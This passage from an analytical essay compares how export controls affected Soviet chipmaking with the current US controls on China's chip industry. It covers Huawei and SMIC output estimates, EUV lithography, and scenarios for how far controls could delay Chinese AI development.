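The gap also may not have been constant. American agencies thought it had narrowed by the mid-1980s, largely because of Western equipment. Even if the agencies overstated the improvement, Soviet factories evidently gained something from the machines, and they would probably have gained it sooner if they could have bought them freely.

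### How each cause made the other worse

An industry under embargo has to make its own silicon, chemicals, furnaces and test equipment. That requires many suppliers to deliver good products at the same time, which the Soviet economy was particularly bad at. Export controls and the Soviet economy may therefore have each made the other's damage worse.

Suppose, for example, that a chip factory runs properly only when every input is good, that imported inputs are always good, and that each domestic input is good 90 percent of the time. A factory with three domestic inputs would run properly 73 percent of the time (0.9³). If export controls forced it to use ten, the figure would fall to 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). With better domestic suppliers, whose inputs were good 99 percent of the time, the same controls would lower the figure only from 97 to 90 percent.

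In this example, the controls alone cause a loss of 7 percentage points, the poor suppliers alone 24, and both together 62, which is twice the sum of the separate losses. Nobody could divide the blame into two fixed shares, because the damage from each cause depends on the other.

The CIA's 1987 study cites an estimate that Soviet chip factories would have made more than ten times as many chips in their existing floor space if they had used American processes and equipment. That suggests the lack of Western technology greatly reduced Soviet chip output. But the estimate assumes that Soviet factories could have run the equipment well. Poor Soviet metals had held the Yerevan plant to less than a twentieth of its rated output, and a chip plant that did as badly would have lost the whole tenfold gain.

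Export controls also made it harder for the Soviet Union to absorb foreign technology. Levin and colleagues note that it often acquired finished products without what it needed to operate and maintain them, and they count this among the failings of the Soviet system. But a legal supplier could have provided engineers, spare parts and training with the machine, which a smuggler often could not. The embargo therefore caused some of what looks like a failure of the Soviet economy.

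The Soviet economy probably did more damage than export controls. It made poor use of imports that no embargo had blocked, and it held back industries that needed little controlled technology. But the controls did more than minor harm to chipmaking, because they forced Soviet industry to make at home the inputs it was worst at making.

### Sufficiency, parity and volume

The Soviet Union largely defeated the controls in the sense that it had enough technology for its most important needs. In 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense judged that the country had achieved "adequacy" in nearly all important military technologies, though it still depended on the West for innovation. The CIA likewise thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for high-priority military and civilian projects that needed only small numbers. Soviet weapon designers also made up for part of the lag by using new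 chips that were still in trial production, while American designers usually waited for full production.

This sufficiency had limits. At the end of 1984 the Soviet Union still had no supercomputer, eight years after an American firm delivered the first commercial one, and the CIA expected such gaps to constrain work on missile defence. Military supply was probably expensive, since Soviet factories had to scrap many more chips for each good one. The country also did not achieve sufficiency by indigenization alone, because many of the machines were Western. The Pentagon warned in its report that "today's adequacy will be tomorrow's obsolescence" if Soviet technology failed to keep pace.

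The Soviet Union did not achieve lasting parity with foreign chipmakers. A few Zelenograd chips were close to the best foreign ones when first released, but the CIA calculated in 1987 that copying left the Soviet Union more than three years behind the United States, because Soviet engineers needed at least that long to adapt an American chip and begin pilot production.

The clearest failure was that Soviet factories made too few chips. Outside the priority projects, computer users faced shortages and delays, and the CIA expected the lack of automation equipment to seriously hinder industrial modernization. In the mid-1980s, Soviet and East European buyers were still importing finished chips through trading companies, perhaps as many as 100 million a year by the Pentagon's estimate. They would have needed far fewer imports if Soviet factories could have supplied the whole economy.

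### Records that could separate the causes

*The Development of the Scientific and Technical Potential*, a Russian study of the Soviet electronics industry in the second half of the 1960s, draws on declassified documents. Similar work on the 1970s and 1980s could test claims now based on intelligence estimates and memoirs.

Western licensing files would show which chipmaking machines CoCom members approved between 1972 and 1979, and whether they let sellers provide training and spare parts. If CoCom members approved large amounts of modern equipment and Soviet output hardly improved, the case that the Soviet economy did more damage would be much stronger.

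Soviet factory records could show why production lines stopped. For example, they could show whether a furnace stood idle because export controls had kept out an American part or because the planned economy had failed, as when a domestic supplier sent impure gas. The most useful comparison would be between imported and Soviet machines in the same factory, with the same quotas and materials.

Silicon provides another test, because exporting countries restricted it around 1980, about when the Malasheviches say the lag began to grow. If the share of good chips fell soon afterward at factories that had relied on imported silicon, the controls were probably responsible. If it was already falling in the 1970s, as pilot plants took on more batch orders, the Malasheviches' explanation would fit better.

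## Whether China can succeed where the Soviet Union failed

Flamm points out that Miller, in *Chip War*, plays down the effect of Western export controls on the Soviet Union but later writes that restrictions on China could be "a devastatingly powerful weapon". Flamm complains that readers are left to wonder what changed between the two cases.

The best reply is that the industry has changed, as Flamm's own figures show. In 1965, 17 American firms made integrated circuits, and a leading production line cost about $1 million. Today three firms in the world make the most advanced chips, and a line costs about $15 billion. Chipmakers print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV lithography machines, according to Lee (2026), in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* A Soviet trader who could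 not get a furnace from one firm could try another, but a Chinese buyer who cannot get an EUV machine from ASML has no other supplier.

Miller can use this reply to defend his change of view on EUV machines, but it works less well for the other goods on the American list. Chinese firms stockpiled older lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, while Washington was still negotiating with its allies. Finished chips are even easier to divert. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that leads the industry, made nearly three million pieces of silicon for AI chips that ended up with Huawei, the main Chinese designer, in breach of American rules. Controls that rely on one supplier also rely on that supplier's government, and the Dutch government at first declined to intervene when Washington objected to ASML's DUV sales.

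### What the United States restricts

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* notes that the rules also cover foreign products made with certain American technology. BIS widened the rules in 2023 and 2024. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor.

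BIS later loosened one part of the controls. In January 2026 it began to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful American AI chip, case by case instead of presuming refusal, as IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains. The Chinese government nevertheless kept Nvidia out of its market, The Wire China reported later that year.

The newest rule, summarised in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a set limit, equivalent to roughly 750 H200s. Most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, because BIS thinks traders may divert them. Foreign factories face tighter checks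 on designs from Chinese customers. BIS also formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme it had already said it would not enforce.

### Three views of China's prospects

Supporters of tight controls on machines expect China to stay behind. Even the simple SN51 took Malin's team three years to copy, and an EUV machine is much harder to copy. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. An engineer who takes the machine apart can measure its mirrors without learning how to polish them. Without EUV, a chipmaker has to make a chip's finest layers in several rounds of printing and etching, which takes longer and spoils more chips, so a shortage of good machines reduces the number of chips produced as well as their quality.

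In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia and that this is evidence the controls are working. He helped design American chip controls as a government official, so he has a stake in the answer, but he publishes his assumptions and others can check them.

Lind and Mastanduno argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that China is a far more capable target than the Soviet Union. Its firms sell to huge markets at home and abroad, and they have already absorbed foreign technology in other industries. In solar power, the government created domestic demand while firms drew on Australian research and Californian venture capital. China now accounts for about 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports. Huawei is building a research centre for chipmaking equipment and has recruited many former employees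 of ASML and its American counterparts.

China can also retaliate in ways the Soviet Union could not. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China has repeatedly restricted exports of minerals such as gallium and germanium in response to American controls. Lind and Mastanduno think the controls may speed up China's progress, since firms short of chips have to write more efficient software. Chinese AI developers who have to use Huawei's chips also find faults that Huawei can then fix, according to Epoch AI, a research institute.

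This is a good reason to expect China to do better than the Soviet Union, but a weaker reason to think the controls help China. Chinese solar firms did not face a comparable embargo on machines, and DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint.

A third group thinks controls only buy time. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that they can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He wants narrower restrictions and sustained investment in American innovation. Miller makes a similar point in a remark that Lind and Mastanduno quote, saying that even the most effective controls can only "throw sand in the gears". He and the analyst Jordan Schneider have also complained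 of "leaky enforcement" that lets American technology reach Huawei's suppliers. Miller's remark does not flatly contradict his book, since a powerful weapon can have only a temporary effect, but "devastatingly powerful" implies a much greater effect than "sand in the gears".

Levin, Hsu and Cho, who blamed the Soviet lag mainly on the Soviet system in their Hoover paper, think China shares some of that system's organisational faults. The evidence is mixed. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. The Soviets had similar trouble getting acquired technology to work. But DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia, whereas a Soviet factory had to take what its assigned supplier sent. Huawei can lose customers, which gives it a reason to improve that Soviet suppliers lacked, although Beijing weakens that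 incentive by keeping Nvidia out.

Chipmaking know-how also seems to be spreading between Chinese firms. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has licensed its two newest processes to another manufacturer, Hua Hong, according to 虎嗅网's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

### How good Chinese chips are

SMIC's latest process, N+3, does not use EUV machines. Its first well-known product was the Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor that Huawei launched in late 2025. SemiAnalysis measured about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6 process. TSMC introduced N6 in 2020, so SMIC was about five years behind in the density of mass-produced chips. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports that N+3 was also 38 percent less dense than 18A, Intel's newest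 process.

SemiAnalysis judged the Kirin 9030 Pro's performance equal to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone. The chip was weakest in power efficiency. Its largest processor core drew 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's small, low-power cores drew 1 watt and did 20 percent more work on a standard type of calculation.

In autumn 2026 Huawei tried to get round the density limit by bonding one piece of silicon on top of another in its Kirin 9050 Pro. Most of the computing circuits are on one piece and most of the fast memory is on the other. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, describes the upper piece as made on SMIC's N+3 process and the lower on the older N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

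Huawei says transistor density rose about 55 percent, from 155 million to 238 million per square millimetre, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). These figures are not comparable with those for ordinary chips, because the new one counts two layers over the same area and the old one is already well above the 113 million that SemiAnalysis measured. A more useful comparison comes from the research firm Bernstein, which estimates that the new chip narrowed Huawei's gap with Apple from about four years to three.

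The stacking design is also original enough to interest an American firm. Qualcomm, whose phone chips compete with Huawei's, will license the patents behind it, according to a Bloomberg report (described in Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*). In the Soviet case, technology flowed mostly from West to East.

The gap is wider for AI chips. Huawei's best, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, so Huawei is at least four years behind. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030. Stacking chips will not close the gap soon, because Nvidia plans to stack its own, denser chips in 2028, two years before Huawei brings the technique to its AI chips.

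### How many AI chips China can make

By a widely quoted estimate, Huawei's output of AI computing power was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025. The Wire China attributes the figure to McGuire, who expects the share to fall to about 2 percent in 2027. Both numbers come from his high case, in which Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate when he wrote. In his middle case, the share falls to 1 percent by 2027.

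The high case now looks realistic for 2025, since Epoch AI also estimate that Huawei made 800,000 chips that year. Both Huawei's and Nvidia's output is growing quickly, and for 2026 Epoch AI expect 1.5 million chips from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia. Adjusted for the computing power of each chip, that is equivalent to 880,000 H100s from Huawei and 23 million from Nvidia, which would give Huawei just under 4 percent of the combined total.

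Much of Huawei's output also depends on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading chip of 2025 found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korean firms. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use foreign memory that the company had stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, 80,000 use newly smuggled memory, 750,000 use a slower type that China can make, and 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

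Memory is therefore a tighter limit than processor silicon for now. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC aims to increase its most advanced production fivefold within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. But extra processors are of little use without enough memory. Chinese memory makers are expanding too, and under an optimistic assumption about that expansion, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be a large increase, but still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

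Other forecasts sound more favourable to China. Bernstein expects Chinese firms' share of the country's AI chip supply to rise from 17 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2027, according to Forkast. But a country can raise its domestic share by importing less. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that importing as many H200s as American rules allow would add more than 250 percent to China's expected computing power for 2026. By refusing them, Beijing is giving up a great deal of computing power now to build up its own industry.

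Chinese institutions under American sanctions have bought restricted chips, and Lind and Mastanduno report that the armed forces have used them in work on nuclear weapons and stealth. China can probably already meet military needs of that size. It would have more difficulty if its armed forces came to depend on the most advanced AI models, which take tens of thousands of chips to train.

### Whether China can make the machines

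According to Lee, Chinese manufacturers have reportedly begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. These shine 193-nanometre light through a thin layer of water, which lets them print smaller patterns. If the machines work well, they could protect China against a cut-off of foreign DUV equipment and help SMIC expand, but SMIC would still face the limits of DUV itself. To make the finest wiring in N+3, SMIC has to turn each printed line into four through repeated coating and etching, and the resulting trenches have visibly sloping walls under an electron microscope.

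How well the machines run in a factory also matters. Samirul Ariff Othman, an analyst whom Lee interviewed, says the challenge now is to make them reliably, keep improving them and get enough good chips from them. Soviet industry had the same problem with Angstrem's 16K memory chip.

The closest parallel to Soviet copying is China's attempt to build an EUV lithography machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype by reverse engineering ASML's technology. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The former ASML engineers know things about the process that Malin's team could not learn from a sample. But ASML needed almost two decades to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips. A team copying ASML can avoid many of its mistakes, but it still has to find or create suppliers for thousands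 of precise parts. Epoch AI thinks that Chinese advanced lithography machines are unlikely to be ready before 2030.

### What a few years' delay is worth

If export controls mainly delay China, their value depends on what happens during the delay. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, relates this to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. In its most advanced form, AI systems would build their successors without human help. Rhodium Group thinks this full automation is not yet possible but may be near, and sees the main dispute as whether it would give the leader a decisive advantage or take effect gradually.

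Rhodium Group also estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. In the first, Washington bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies. In the second, Washington enforces strict controls on renting and smuggling and stops H200 sales.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
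| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bargaining | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls widen the gap in every case, but by 2030 its size depends heavily on how well Chinese factories do. The gap under strict controls if the factories do well is no larger than the gap under bargaining if they do badly.

These ratios can be roughly converted into delays. McGuire gives the growth in computing power for the largest AI training runs as 4.2 times a year. If both countries' computing power grew at that rate, a country with G times less would reach the leader's present level in ln G / ln 4.2 years. That is about 16 months for a gap of 7 times and 21 months for a gap of 12 times, so strict controls would lengthen China's delay by roughly five months in 2027. In 2030 they would lengthen it by about ten months if Chinese output grew slowly and four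 if it grew quickly. If computing power only doubled each year, all these delays would be about twice as long. They would be shorter if Chinese developers narrowed the gap in other ways, such as training their models on the outputs of American ones.

A five-month lead would matter little if AI improved at a steady pace, but it would matter more if American developers automated their research first. If that made their progress four times as fast, they would advance as far in five months as they would have in 20 at the old pace, and their lead would keep growing until Chinese developers automated their research too. The fourfold speedup is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure. It could be small if scarce chips for experiments limited the pace of research, though a chip shortage would then also hold China back more.

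The drawbacks of export controls also depend on how soon powerful AI arrives. Anthropic, the American AI developer, estimates that it may arrive by 2027 and argues for strict controls now. If that estimate is right, the United States would get most of the benefit of controls before China could build a self-sufficient chip industry. If AI develops more gradually, Lind and Mastanduno's warning carries more weight, because American firms would compete with that industry for decades. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, expected gradual development and argued that tighter controls would only hasten Chinese self-reliance. Nvidia stood to gain from sales to China.

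Some supporters of controls want the extra time for safety. According to Rhodium Group, they argue that the United States can risk slowing its AI development only if China slows down too. By that argument, a delay would be valuable even if it gave neither country a decisive lead, provided American developers used it to slow down.

Rhodium Group thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will probably keep Washington from fully committing to either policy, while Beijing continues to build its own chip industry. The United States would then bear much of the long-term cost of controls but delay China less.
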